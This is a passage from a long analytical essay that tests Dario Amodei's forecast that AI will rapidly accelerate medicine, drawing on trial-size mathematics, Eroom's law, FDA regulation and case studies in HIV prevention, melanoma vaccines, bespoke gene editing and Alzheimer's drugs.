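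A program that uses the results of each round of experiments to choose the next round cannot run all the rounds at once. If each round is a mouse study that takes three months, ten well-chosen rounds would take two and a half years. A laboratory with enough mice could test every combination at once and finish in three months. Choosing well saves money and animals, but it saves time only when it reduces the number of rounds, or when the laboratory is too small to test everything at once.

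### Simulating the cell instead

The most ambitious plan is to replace experiments with a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a real cell would respond. McCarty says he hopes to see an accurate one before he dies. With such a model, scientists could test a million ideas overnight and take only the best to the laboratory.

A basic test of such a model is whether it can predict what happens when scientists change the activity of one or two genes. Each change, called a perturbation, affects many other genes, and researchers can measure the effects by reading the cell's RNA. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million pairs. Nobody could test them all, even in one type of cell, so a model that predicted the results would be very valuable.

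Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from huge datasets before being adapted to a particular task. These five had learned from RNA readings from millions of cells. The first test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

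The models were compared with two very simple methods. One always predicted that nothing would change. The other added up the separate effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale. If increasing gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and increasing gene B quadruples it, this method predicts that increasing both will raise it eightfold. Every deep-learning model made substantially larger errors than the adding method.

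Adding the effects of individual genes works well because most combinations don't produce surprises. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors found surprising effects in about 4% of the cases they examined. Biologists most need a model for these cases, since they can do the addition themselves. But none of the models was better at finding them than the method that predicted no change.

In a second test, some of the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently beat a method that predicted the average effect in the training data for every gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to check the study's code, which makes it less likely that the models were used badly. But the study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, which may behave differently from cells in the body.

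A simple linear model did consistently win after it was first trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells had helped very little. This fits the earlier point about snapshots, because data from undisturbed cells contain little evidence about how cells respond to interference.

Others have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at the drug company Pfizer, beat the leading deep-learning models with a simple method of their own in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as established prediction models. Cells with a changed gene tend to differ from untouched cells in similar ways, whichever gene it is, so a model can score well without learning what any particular gene does.

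Later results are more mixed. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* introduced a model that learns from many different perturbation experiments together and reported that it predicted unseen experiments better than CPA and GEARS, two of the models in the 2025 test. On a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* again favors the simpler method, based on four datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to recent tests in which foundation models do better on some measures of accuracy and concludes that "the jury is still out".

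A virtual cell is a specialized model that can run without a general agent. Agents could write and test many versions of it quickly, but better code can't make up for missing experimental data. The evidence suggests funding many more perturbation experiments, in more types of cell, which robots are well suited to run. Protein folding was in a similar position before scientists had filled the archive that AlphaFold learned from. Collecting enough data on cells may take longer, because a protein usually has one main shape to record, while a cell's response depends on its type, its surroundings and the time since the perturbation.

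Individual animals can also respond differently to the same change. When scientists deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed normal, apparently because other proteins took over the missing protein's work. A model of a single cell wouldn't explain why some mice lived, and it wouldn't include the liver that breaks down a drug or the signals that a tumor sends to distant organs before it spreads. Even with an excellent cell model, researchers would have to test drugs in animals and then in people.

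## Would better drugs make clinical trials fast?

Amodei thinks clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to measure the benefit and the harm, and regulators face difficult tradeoffs. He also blames bureaucracy. A drug with a large and obvious benefit would need a smaller trial and could win approval sooner. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two.

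He concludes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, and his forecast depends heavily on that figure. In a decade, one-year trials would give researchers the "few tries" he thinks they need, whereas trials of seven or eight years would allow only one round of learning from patients.

### Why a stronger drug needs fewer patients

Some patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite it, so a trial's two groups will differ a little even if the drug does nothing. Researchers need enough patients to tell a real benefit from chance. The number depends on the standardized effect, which is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients vary. If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, a drug that lowers it by 3 points has a standardized effect of 0.2, and one that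 lowers it by 12 points has 0.8.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when the drug does nothing (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that is real (the power). To achieve both, each group needs about

16 / (standardized effect)²

patients. That is 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 25 for an effect of 0.8, so a drug four times as strong needs a sixteenth as many patients.

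The 16 comes from how large a drug's benefit must be to stand out from chance. With n patients in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between the two averages by √(2/n) standard deviations. The real benefit has to be about 2.8 times that size. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms down to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, or roughly 16.

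Trials that measure survival use a different formula, because they learn mainly from the patients who die. Researchers express the benefit as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that at any given time, patients on the drug are dying at 80% of the rate of the others. Luck typically shifts the natural logarithm of this ratio by 2/√(deaths), and the same factor of 2.8 applies, so the trial needs about

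31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

deaths in total. That is about 630 for a hazard ratio of 0.8 and 65 for 0.5. The formula also works for other events, such as heart attacks or broken bones. The table shows roughly how many people researchers would have to follow for one year to see enough events.

| Effect of the drug | Events needed | People needed if 10% of untreated patients have an event each year | People needed if 1% do |
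| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts the rate by a fifth (hazard ratio 0.8) | 630 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| Halves the rate (hazard ratio 0.5) | 65 | 870 | 8,700 |

Amodei is therefore right that weak drugs make trials large. But the frequency of the event a drug is meant to prevent matters as much as the drug's strength. Testing a drug that halves the risk of a rare event can take more people than testing a weak drug for a common one.

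### What a strong effect can't shorten

A smaller trial isn't necessarily much faster. Suppose 40 hospitals each enroll one patient a month, and doctors judge the result after a year of treatment. The trial with 400 patients per group takes 20 months to fill and 32 months to finish. The trial with 25 per group fills in five or six weeks and finishes in just over 13 months. It needs a sixteenth as many patients but is only 2.4 times faster, because the last patient still has to take the drug for a year.

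Adding hospitals shortens recruitment, and adding patients makes events accumulate faster, but neither helps if a drug's benefit takes years to appear. For example, a drug that prevents the earliest changes in a slow disease might make no visible difference until long after treatment starts.

Safety testing also limits how small and short trials can be. If a drug injures one person in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it before researchers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial of ordinary size would probably miss such a harm, however well the drug works. Under international guidelines, companies should test a drug for long-term treatment of a disease that isn't life-threatening on about 1,500 people in all, including at least 100 for a full year. A trial of 50 patients might prove that such a drug works, but it would not meet that safety standard.

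The COVID-19 vaccines illustrate most of these limits. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 43,000 people. By the final analysis in November 2020, 170 had fallen ill with COVID, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Few medicines have such a large effect, but the companies still needed tens of thousands of volunteers because fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill during the trial. If the virus had been less common, they would have had to wait longer or recruit more people.

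Amodei's nine months run from the first human injection of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine, in March 2020, to the FDA's emergency authorization in December. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021. Companies saved time by overlapping their trial phases, and governments saved time by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Before authorizing a vaccine, the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to be monitored for safety for two months after their last dose. That monitoring alone would have taken the full two months Amodei suggests. Regulators could have met his schedule only by accepting less safety data and weaker evidence of benefit, such as antibody levels. Millions of people had been vaccinated before doctors discovered one side effect, heart inflammation in roughly one in 10,000 young men after the second dose. Still, thousands of people were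 dying of COVID every day in late 2020, so an earlier decision on weaker evidence might have saved far more lives than it put at risk.

### Teslo's reply

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), by Ruxandra Teslo, is the most detailed criticism of Amodei's view of trials. Teslo is a geneticist and a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for more and faster trials. She was responding to an interview in which, by her account, Amodei said that trials would take one year. In the transcript published by Patel, Patel supposes that they take a year, while Amodei says they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies, because Amodei's essay gives a figure of about one year.

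Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI might design drugs that nearly always work, but companies would still have to recruit patients at many sites, ship vials that must stay cold, satisfy unclear rules and wait for results.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Tests of osteoporosis drugs on rats with their ovaries removed predict the response in people unusually well. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Companies would be developing many osteoporosis drugs if better candidates were enough, but Teslo counts only two in late-stage trials. She blames the need to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent and depend on falls as well as bone strength. These trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years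 and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

A better drug would shorten such a trial, but the trial would still be large and expensive. If 1% of untreated people had the relevant fracture each year, testing a drug that halved the rate would require 8,700 people for a year. Teslo's explanation for the lack of investment may also be incomplete, because cheap and fairly effective osteoporosis drugs already exist and reduce the potential sales of a new one.

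Slow trials seem to discourage investment. In a 2015 study of cancer research, economists found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which give quicker results, in about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of those for solid tumors. The economists estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. If AI multiplied the number of good candidates and trials stayed slow, money would therefore shift toward diseases with quick results and away from prevention, especially the prevention of ageing.

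### Do better drugs need more human data first?

Teslo also questions where the highly effective drugs would come from. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. To predict human results with near certainty, these systems would need much more data from patients, which only trials can supply.

Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) illustrates this with CAR-T, a therapy that uses a patient's own reprogrammed immune cells. The first versions killed tumor cells well in the laboratory but produced no lasting benefit in patients. Researchers measured the engineered cells in the blood of small groups of patients, usually fewer than ten, and found that the cells recognized the cancer but soon disappeared. Immunologists already knew that such cells need a second activating signal to keep working. In 2011 Carl June's group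 at the University of Pennsylvania reported treating a patient with a very low dose of cells that carried this second signal. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months, which surprised their designers.

The final stage supports Amodei. In the trial that led to the first CAR-T approval in 2017, 82% of the children and young adults treated for a relapsed leukemia went into complete remission. About 55 to 60% survived for five years, compared with 10 to 20% of such patients previously. These results were good enough for the FDA to approve the treatment after a Phase 2 trial. But researchers achieved them only after years of failures in patients. Teslo counts nearly two decades of clinical studies, though her account begins in the mid-2000s, about 12 years before approval. An AI that knew immunology well might have included the second signal from the start, but it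 would have had much more difficulty predicting how strongly the cells would multiply in a patient.

Readers raised a different objection in comments on Asimov Press. One argued that Teslo has today's narrow AI in mind, while Amodei means an AI at least as capable as the best researchers. Such an AI might invent accurate simulations or grow miniature organs from a patient's cells, and so learn a hundred times faster than clinical trials allow. If every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking the AI's drug, the reader wrote, nobody would need 15 years of long-term studies.

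This is convincing for people who are visibly ill and would not recover without treatment. If 20 patients with a uniformly fatal disease recover, the trial doesn't need a placebo group. The argument doesn't work for prevention, because a healthy 50-year-old who takes a drug against Alzheimer's looks the same after six months whether or not it works. A few months is also too short to tell whether a cancer will return or whether the drug will slowly damage the kidneys. The reader also assumes that the AI can already predict with 99% certainty what happens in people, and Teslo doubts that anyone can reach that level without the trials.

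### Sofosbuvir: how fast did a cure go?

The hepatitis C drugs that arrived too late for Amodei's father are a good test, because they work as well as the drugs he expects from AI. The most important is sofosbuvir, which blocks the enzyme that the virus uses to copy itself. Chemists at Pharmasset, which Gilead later bought, first made it in 2007. Human tests of a mixture of two closely related forms of the molecule began in 2009, and the FDA approved sofosbuvir in December 2013. It took about six years to get from first synthesis to approval, including between four and five years from the start of human testing.

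Few drugs have had better conditions for a fast trial than sofosbuvir, which treats hepatitis C. Millions of people had the disease, treatment usually lasted 12 weeks, and doctors could tell whether a patient was cured by testing their blood for the virus 12 weeks after treatment ended. In one Phase 3 trial, 78% of patients who took sofosbuvir with an older drug, ribavirin, were free of the virus, compared with none on placebo. Seven patients in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

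Gilead nevertheless ran four main Phase 3 trials with about 1,300 people. Knowing that a drug works doesn't tell doctors how long to give it, or whether it works as well against every strain of the virus and in patients with badly scarred livers. Those questions involve smaller differences. In one trial, extending treatment from 12 weeks to 16 raised the cure rate from 50% to 73%, and detecting that difference takes many more than 14 patients.

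Two successive 24-week trials and the FDA's eight-month review account for about 19 months of the delay. The rest went on early safety tests, choosing doses, manufacturing, recruitment and planning the next trial, and better organization could have shortened most of these. Imatinib, a leukemia pill with similarly dramatic early results, took just under three years to go from its first human dose in June 1998 to approval in May 2001. These two drugs suggest that a highly effective drug can halve the usual time in trials, but they don't support a typical figure of one year.

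Many people also went without the cure after it was approved. Amodei writes that medicines generally reach patients once developed, but sofosbuvir went on sale in the United States at $84,000 for a 12-week course, and many insurers restricted it to the sickest people. According to the World Health Organization, only about one in five people with chronic hepatitis C had received treatment by the end of 2022.

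### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a stock analyst, and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this observed trend Eroom's law, Moore's law spelled backwards, because drug research has become exponentially more expensive while computer chips have improved exponentially.

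OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the total decline at about 80-fold. Meanwhile, the chemistry used to make large numbers of candidate molecules improved 800-fold, and DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold. OpenAI also says that the cost per approved drug has risen from about $5 million in the 1960s to $2.6 billion. That is a 520-fold increase over a shorter period, so the two comparisons can't be measuring the same thing. In The Century of Biology, estimates of the current cost range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, depending on whether they include failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

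Eroom's law is further evidence that better discovery tools don't automatically bring more medicines. According to a government-commissioned report quoted in The Century of Biology, only about 7% of direct spending on a new drug goes to work before human trials, while about 68% goes to the three phases of trials. Most of the rest pays for studies after approval. According to OpenAI, the average length of trials also rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018, while the FDA's review time has fallen from about 27 months to 10 since 1992.

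One of Scannell's explanations for the law involves trial size. He and his colleagues compared drug companies to songwriters who have to outdo the Beatles while the Beatles catalog is free. Old drugs become cheap generics, and a new drug has to be better than they are, so each success makes the next comparison harder. Suppose an existing treatment has a standardized effect of 0.6 over placebo and a new one has 0.8. The new drug is very good, but a trial comparing the two has to detect a difference of 0.2, which takes 400 patients per group. Only a drug far better than everything before it can be tested in the small trial that Amodei describes.

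He would answer that powerful AI won't produce slight improvements. Trials can cost up to $500,000 per patient, according to the head of science at the drug company Regeneron. At that price, a trial of 800 patients costs $400 million and a trial of 50 costs $25 million. A series of drugs with very large effects could reverse Eroom's law, at least in diseases that have no good treatment.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

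In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. Drugs with larger effects would shorten some trials without any reform, he writes, but a flood of new candidates would "simply jam or overload" the system. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to replace slow experiments with AI simulation or analysis, so that they can adopt these methods as soon as the methods work.

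| Proposal | What it would replace | Evidence a regulator would need | FDA practice by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated dosing | Some of the trials that compare many doses | Predictions, made in advance, that match drug levels and responses in later patients | Accepts models in support of a dose, alongside data from patients |
| Simulated toxicology | Safety tests in several animal species | Correct predictions for drugs already known to be safe or harmful in people | Announced a plan in 2025 to phase out many animal tests, starting with antibodies |
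| Synthetic control groups | Some or all of the patients on placebo or standard treatment | The same answers as past trials that assigned patients at random | Accepts records of past patients in some cases, mainly rare diseases |
| Surrogate endpoints | Waiting for survival, fractures or disability | Many trials in which changing the marker also changed the outcome | Accepts many, often on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit |

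Simulated dosing is probably the easiest of these to justify. Researchers measure how the body absorbs and removes a drug in every trial, so they have data to learn from and can check each prediction within days.

An AI that predicts toxicity has to be compared with animal tests, which are far from perfect. In 2006 six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. A model that predicted such reactions would improve on monkey tests, but developers have few cases like this to train it on.

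Synthetic controls could cut the number of patients needed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from 800 to about 200, if researchers have excellent records of thousands of untreated people. They would not have to recruit a second group, and chance would have less influence on the comparison. But the formula accounts only for chance. If the new patients are slightly healthier than the old ones, by 0.1 standard deviations, the resulting bias is half the size of an effect of 0.2 but only an eighth the size of an effect of 0.8. Synthetic controls are therefore more reliable for the very strong drugs that Amodei expects than for the weak ones that make today's trials so large.

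In 2017 the FDA approved a drug for a fatal childhood brain disease after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated ones from earlier records. But such comparisons can mislead. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer extremely high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, because women treated this way seemed to live longer than past patients. Randomized trials later found little or no improvement in survival. The treated women had been healthier than the past patients to begin with.

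OpenAI's paper proposes linking medical records and laboratory results for researchers to use, giving universities access to advanced AI, training scientists, and expanding the capacity for trials. It doesn't ask for new standards of evidence. It cites an estimate that AI tools for designing trials, finding patients and watching for side effects could shorten the clinical stage by more than 20%, from an average of 7.5 years to about 6. Teslo agrees that AI can help with paperwork and recruitment, but thinks the savings will be small without deep regulatory reform.

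Her main proposal is to copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trials. People in the industry told her that trials there begin about twice as fast as in the United States. This change would require no AI and would speed up small, informative studies like those that improved CAR-T.

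### How surrogate endpoints fail

Surrogate endpoints can save the most time, especially in slow diseases, and Amodei singles out ageing and neurodegeneration. They worked well in trials of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug. Researchers measured virus in the blood instead of waiting decades for liver failure or cancer, and patients who cleared the virus almost always stayed clear of it.

Other surrogates have misled doctors. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A randomized trial of about 1,500 patients later found that two of the drugs increased deaths, with 63 among patients taking them and 26 among those taking a placebo. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumor growth. Later trials found that it didn't help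 women live longer, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

A marker that predicts who will die can therefore be useless for judging a drug. Researchers need to show that when treatments change the marker, they also change the outcome by a predictable amount, which takes many completed trials with different drugs. AI could find promising markers in large datasets and help analyze the trials, but researchers would still have to wait for the patients' outcomes. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years. Teslo, who studied it, writes that it was slow because companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for a marker that every competitor could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque, not because scientific ability was lacking. A very capable AI would have met the same obstacles.

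A reader commenting on her essay worried that companies would advertise drugs as effective without checking the real outcome. Another commenter accepted that some drugs would be less effective if patients got more drugs overall. That trade is reasonable for a fatal disease with no treatment, but a misleading surrogate for a preventive pill taken by millions of healthy people could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

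### What the FDA has accepted so far

In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, a specialized program called AIM-NASH that assesses liver disease in clinical trials. OpenAI reports that the agency also started using AI in its own reviews in 2025, and issued guidance asking companies for more evidence when relying on a model carries more risk. One planned trial, for the rare brain disorder FOXG1 syndrome, will compare treated patients with histories drawn from other patients' medical records, and OpenAI says the FDA agrees with the design.

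Epstein and Niazi, in their August 2026 Petrie-Flom Center commentary, approve of this direction but want the FDA to move much faster. They suggest that the agency state which uncertainty each required piece of evidence is meant to resolve, and accept a validated model or a small study instead if either can resolve it. For biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs, laboratory comparisons can already make an additional effectiveness trial unnecessary. They think a real trial is still needed for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. They also want developers to test their models against patient outcomes, not just against other models.

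Their rule would remove trials that add nothing, but it wouldn't give Amodei a one-year path for most new drugs, because uncertainty is greatest for new targets. Similarly, AIM-NASH can make reading liver samples faster and more consistent, but patients in NASH trials usually take the drug for a year or more before doctors collect the second sample.

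## Which of the promised benefits need general agents, taken one by one?

Doctors can learn in a year or two whether an injection prevents HIV, but it would take them most of a century to learn whether a pill doubles the human lifespan. The obstacle to progress also varies among the conditions in Amodei's forecast. It may be an unknown cause, a missing measurement or a lack of money, so general agents would help with some conditions much more than others.

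### Infectious disease: the drug works, but few people have it

Gilead's lenacapavir comes close to Amodei's "reliable prevention". It blocks the protein shell that HIV builds around its genes, and people need only two injections a year. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it caught HIV. The researchers estimated that about 2.4% of similar women were catching HIV each year without the drug. The FDA approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025.

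About 1.3 million people still acquire HIV each year, according to Gilead. Reuters' *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug* (2026) reports that the United States and the Global Fund, which pays for medicines in poorer countries, have raised their target for lenacapavir from 2 million people to 3 million by 2028. Doctors Without Borders called the extra million "a tiny fraction of what's needed".

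A rough calculation supports the charity's position. If all 3 million people were at as much risk as the women in the trial and took the drug at the same time, it would prevent about 72,000 infections a year, or 5 to 6% of all new infections. Preventing half would take at least 27 million users, and probably many more, because most people face a lower risk.

The main obstacle is money. Lenacapavir's American list price is about $28,000 a year, but generic manufacturers have promised to sell it to poorer countries for about $40 a year. At that price, supplying 27 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year, not including pay for the staff who give the injections. Gilead has licensed six generic manufacturers and expects large-scale supply from 2027. South Africa, where about 160,000 people acquire HIV each year, began its rollout in June 2026 while international funding was under pressure,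 according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Next HIV Battle Isn't About Science, It's About Access*. An AI agent could plan deliveries or remind people of appointments, but governments don't need one to buy more doses.

Gilead's record gives some support to Amodei's view that new medicines generally reach people. The company says lenacapavir is the first HIV preventive to arrive in sub-Saharan Africa in the year the United States approved it.

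Many other infections still lack a good vaccine, and specialized tools already help design vaccines. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID vaccine made with particles that University of Washington researchers had designed using protein-modeling software. But a lack of funding may delay even a well-designed vaccine. A tuberculosis vaccine called M72/AS01E roughly halved cases of the disease in a trial whose first results came out in 2018. Its Phase 3 trial, in about 20,000 people, began only in 2024, after two charities promised $550 million.

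Drug-resistant bacteria are a better case for agents because they keep evolving, so researchers have to keep responding. A system that could redesign an antibiotic for each new strain would be worth more than one that found a single drug, as long as someone paid for the antibiotics.

### Cancer: a vaccine for each tumor

In October 2026 Moderna and Merck released detailed Phase 3 results for intismeran autogene, a vaccine that Moderna makes separately for each patient. Patients receive it after surgeons remove their melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and it trains the immune system to find any cancer cells left behind.

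1. A laboratory reads the DNA of the tumor and of the patient's healthy cells, and software lists the mutations found only in the tumor.
2. A machine-learning program predicts which mutations the immune system will be able to see. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, using molecules that differ from person to person, so a mutation can be visible in one patient and hidden in another.
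3. Moderna encodes up to 34 of the most promising fragments in mRNA.
4. Doctors inject the vaccine every three weeks, up to nine times. As with other mRNA vaccines, the patient's own cells then make what the mRNA encodes.

The trial randomly assigned 1,137 patients to the vaccine or a placebo in a 2:1 ratio. Everyone also received Merck's drug Keytruda, which stops cancer cells from switching off an immune attack. GeekWeek's *Przełom w walce z czerniakiem. Szczepionka mRNA ogranicza nawroty o 42 proc* ("Breakthrough in the fight against melanoma. mRNA vaccine cuts recurrences by 42%") gives the main results.

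| Result | Vaccine and Keytruda | Keytruda alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive with no recurrence after two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| No spread to distant organs after two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The vaccine therefore prevented recurrence or death within two years in about one patient in eight. That is a large benefit for a cancer treatment, but nearly 18 of every 100 patients still had a recurrence or died. If Keytruda alone is the baseline, the 95% reduction that Amodei thinks possible would leave fewer than two in 100.

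RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) reports that the vaccine reduced risk by 42% overall, and by 58% when the analysis covered only the period after the first six months. The vaccine may need time to work. But the second analysis leaves out patients whose cancer returned early, so the 42% figure is a better guide for someone deciding whether to start.

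Many technology enthusiasts cited Merck and Moderna's melanoma vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer treatments, a claim Transformer calls "a huge stretch". Transformer says the developers used "humble" machine-learning techniques and dates the first human trials to September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The trials must have started earlier, because Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma* describes five-year results from the Phase 2 trial. Moderna began its first trial in 2017. If the vaccine goes on sale in 2027, as the company expects, it will have taken ten years to get from the first human test to market.

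Regulators may have added to the wait. According to BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles as Merck-partnered mRNA cancer vaccine meets Phase 3*, the companies asked in 2024 about seeking approval on their Phase 2 data, and the FDA discouraged them. The Phase 2 trial had 157 patients and showed a 49% reduction in risk after five years, close to the larger trial's result. Accepting the Phase 2 data could have brought the vaccine forward by two or three years. The FDA couldn't know then that the result would hold up, and nobody yet knows how much longer vaccinated patients live.

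Amodei predicted that AI would help doctors adapt treatment to each tumor's genome, which he described as "hugely expensive in time and human expertise". Specialized software already does much of that expert work for this vaccine, but Moderna still has to manufacture a separate batch for every patient.

A general agent might do more to explain why the vaccine fails in some people, or to choose combinations of treatments for harder cancers. According to Transformer, "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases. An analyst quoted in KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* was disappointed by the results because "melanoma was supposed to be the best case". Melanomas usually carry many mutations, which give a vaccine more targets. The companies are testing the vaccine in lung, kidney and bladder cancer, which will show how far the method extends beyond melanoma.

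Amodei also forecasts 95% fewer new cancer cases, but prevention takes longer to prove than treatment. The vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, went on sale in 2006. A Swedish study of 1.7 million girls and women did not show until 2020 that vaccination before the age of 17 had cut cervical cancer by 88%. An equally effective preventive for another slow-developing cancer could reach the market within Amodei's ten years, but the drop in cases might not be visible by the end of the decade.

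### Genetic disease: six and a half months for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which affects about one baby in 1.3 million. A fault in a liver enzyme lets ammonia build up in the blood and damage the brain, and about half of affected babies die in their first week. According to the Greek site HealthStat, citing the New York Times, work on his treatment began on 8 August, when his doctor emailed the gene-editing researcher Kiran Musunuru asking for help. KJ received his first infusion on 25 February 2025, 201 days after that email.

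The treatment was a base editor, a form of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Tiny fat particles carried it to KJ's liver. Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* reports that the editor corrected 42% of liver cells in mice before doctors gave it to him. The team also tested its safety in monkeys.

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026), which treated KJ, said that a year later he was walking and talking, needed less medicine and could eat more protein. One of his doctors cautioned that the treatment "isn't a cure". KJ is a single patient with no comparison group, but untreated babies with severe cases do so badly that his improvement is encouraging.

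Specialists did this with existing methods, before general research agents were widely available. They already knew the cause, which DNA letter to change and how to reach the liver. They still relied on decades of publicly funded research, and most of the work was physical.

Repeating it is harder. HealthStat counts more than 7,000 rare diseases, and many can result from dozens of different mutations. A team that took 201 days for each treatment would finish fewer than two a year. In March 2026, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *New FDA Plausible Mechanism Framework Spurs Development of Personalized In Vivo Prime* described a more adaptable editor for seven related liver diseases. The editor corrected 30 to 40% of the faulty gene copies in preclinical tests, and researchers usually consider 10% enough to help patients. The doctors want to enroll patients with all seven diseases in one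 trial.

Agents could plausibly help here. For each new mutation, someone has to choose an editor, check where else in the genome it might cut, plan the tests and prepare documents for regulators. Specialized programs already make some of the predictions, and an agent could link the steps for hundreds of mutations at once. Animal tests and manufacturing would still take time.

Regulation and money have also limited progress. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* reports that EveryONE Medicines, which developed bespoke therapies, announced in March 2026 that it would close. A source blamed the FDA's new "plausible mechanism" pathway, which still required a separate application for each drug. The draft pathway lets developers rely on small trials and records of untreated patients if they can show that a therapy corrects a known cause. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and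 play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the agency went further in October, with a framework for therapies that benefit different groups of patients with the same disease. If it works as intended, developers could change the part of a drug that finds the mutation without starting again.

Outside the liver, the limit is scientific, because the fat particles that carried KJ's treatment collect mainly in the liver, and diseases of the brain or muscles need a different carrier. Dyno Therapeutics uses specialized machine learning to design virus shells that deliver genes to such organs, though a general system might propose a carrier that nobody has tried.

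The other half of Amodei's prediction, preventing genetic disease through embryo screening, needs less invention. Fertility clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases since 1990. But only about one American baby in 40 is born through in vitro fertilization, and many parents learn they carry a harmful mutation only after having a sick child. Cheaper genetic tests before pregnancy and cheaper fertility treatment would prevent more of these diseases than better AI. Screening for diseases that involve hundreds of genes is a harder scientific problem.

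### Alzheimer's disease: treatments that slow it slightly

Two antibody drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, clear clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain. Doctors rate patients' memory and everyday ability on an 18-point scale, where a higher score means worse dementia. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* gives the benefits of both drugs in their main trials. The third drug in the table, diranersen, makes brain cells produce less of another protein, tau. Its figures come from Volpe (2026), *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*.

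| Drug | Target | Length of treatment | Slower decline than the comparison group | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | 18 months | 27% | 0.45 |
| Donanemab (patients with less tau) | Amyloid | 18 months | 36% | 0.67 |
| Diranersen (Phase 2) | Tau | 22 months | 38% | 1.09 |

Patients on lecanemab kept getting worse, but more slowly. The scores of patients on placebo rose (worsened) by an average of 1.66 points in 18 months, according to *Clinical meaningfulness of anti‐amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease*. At that rate, a 0.45-point difference equals about five months of decline.

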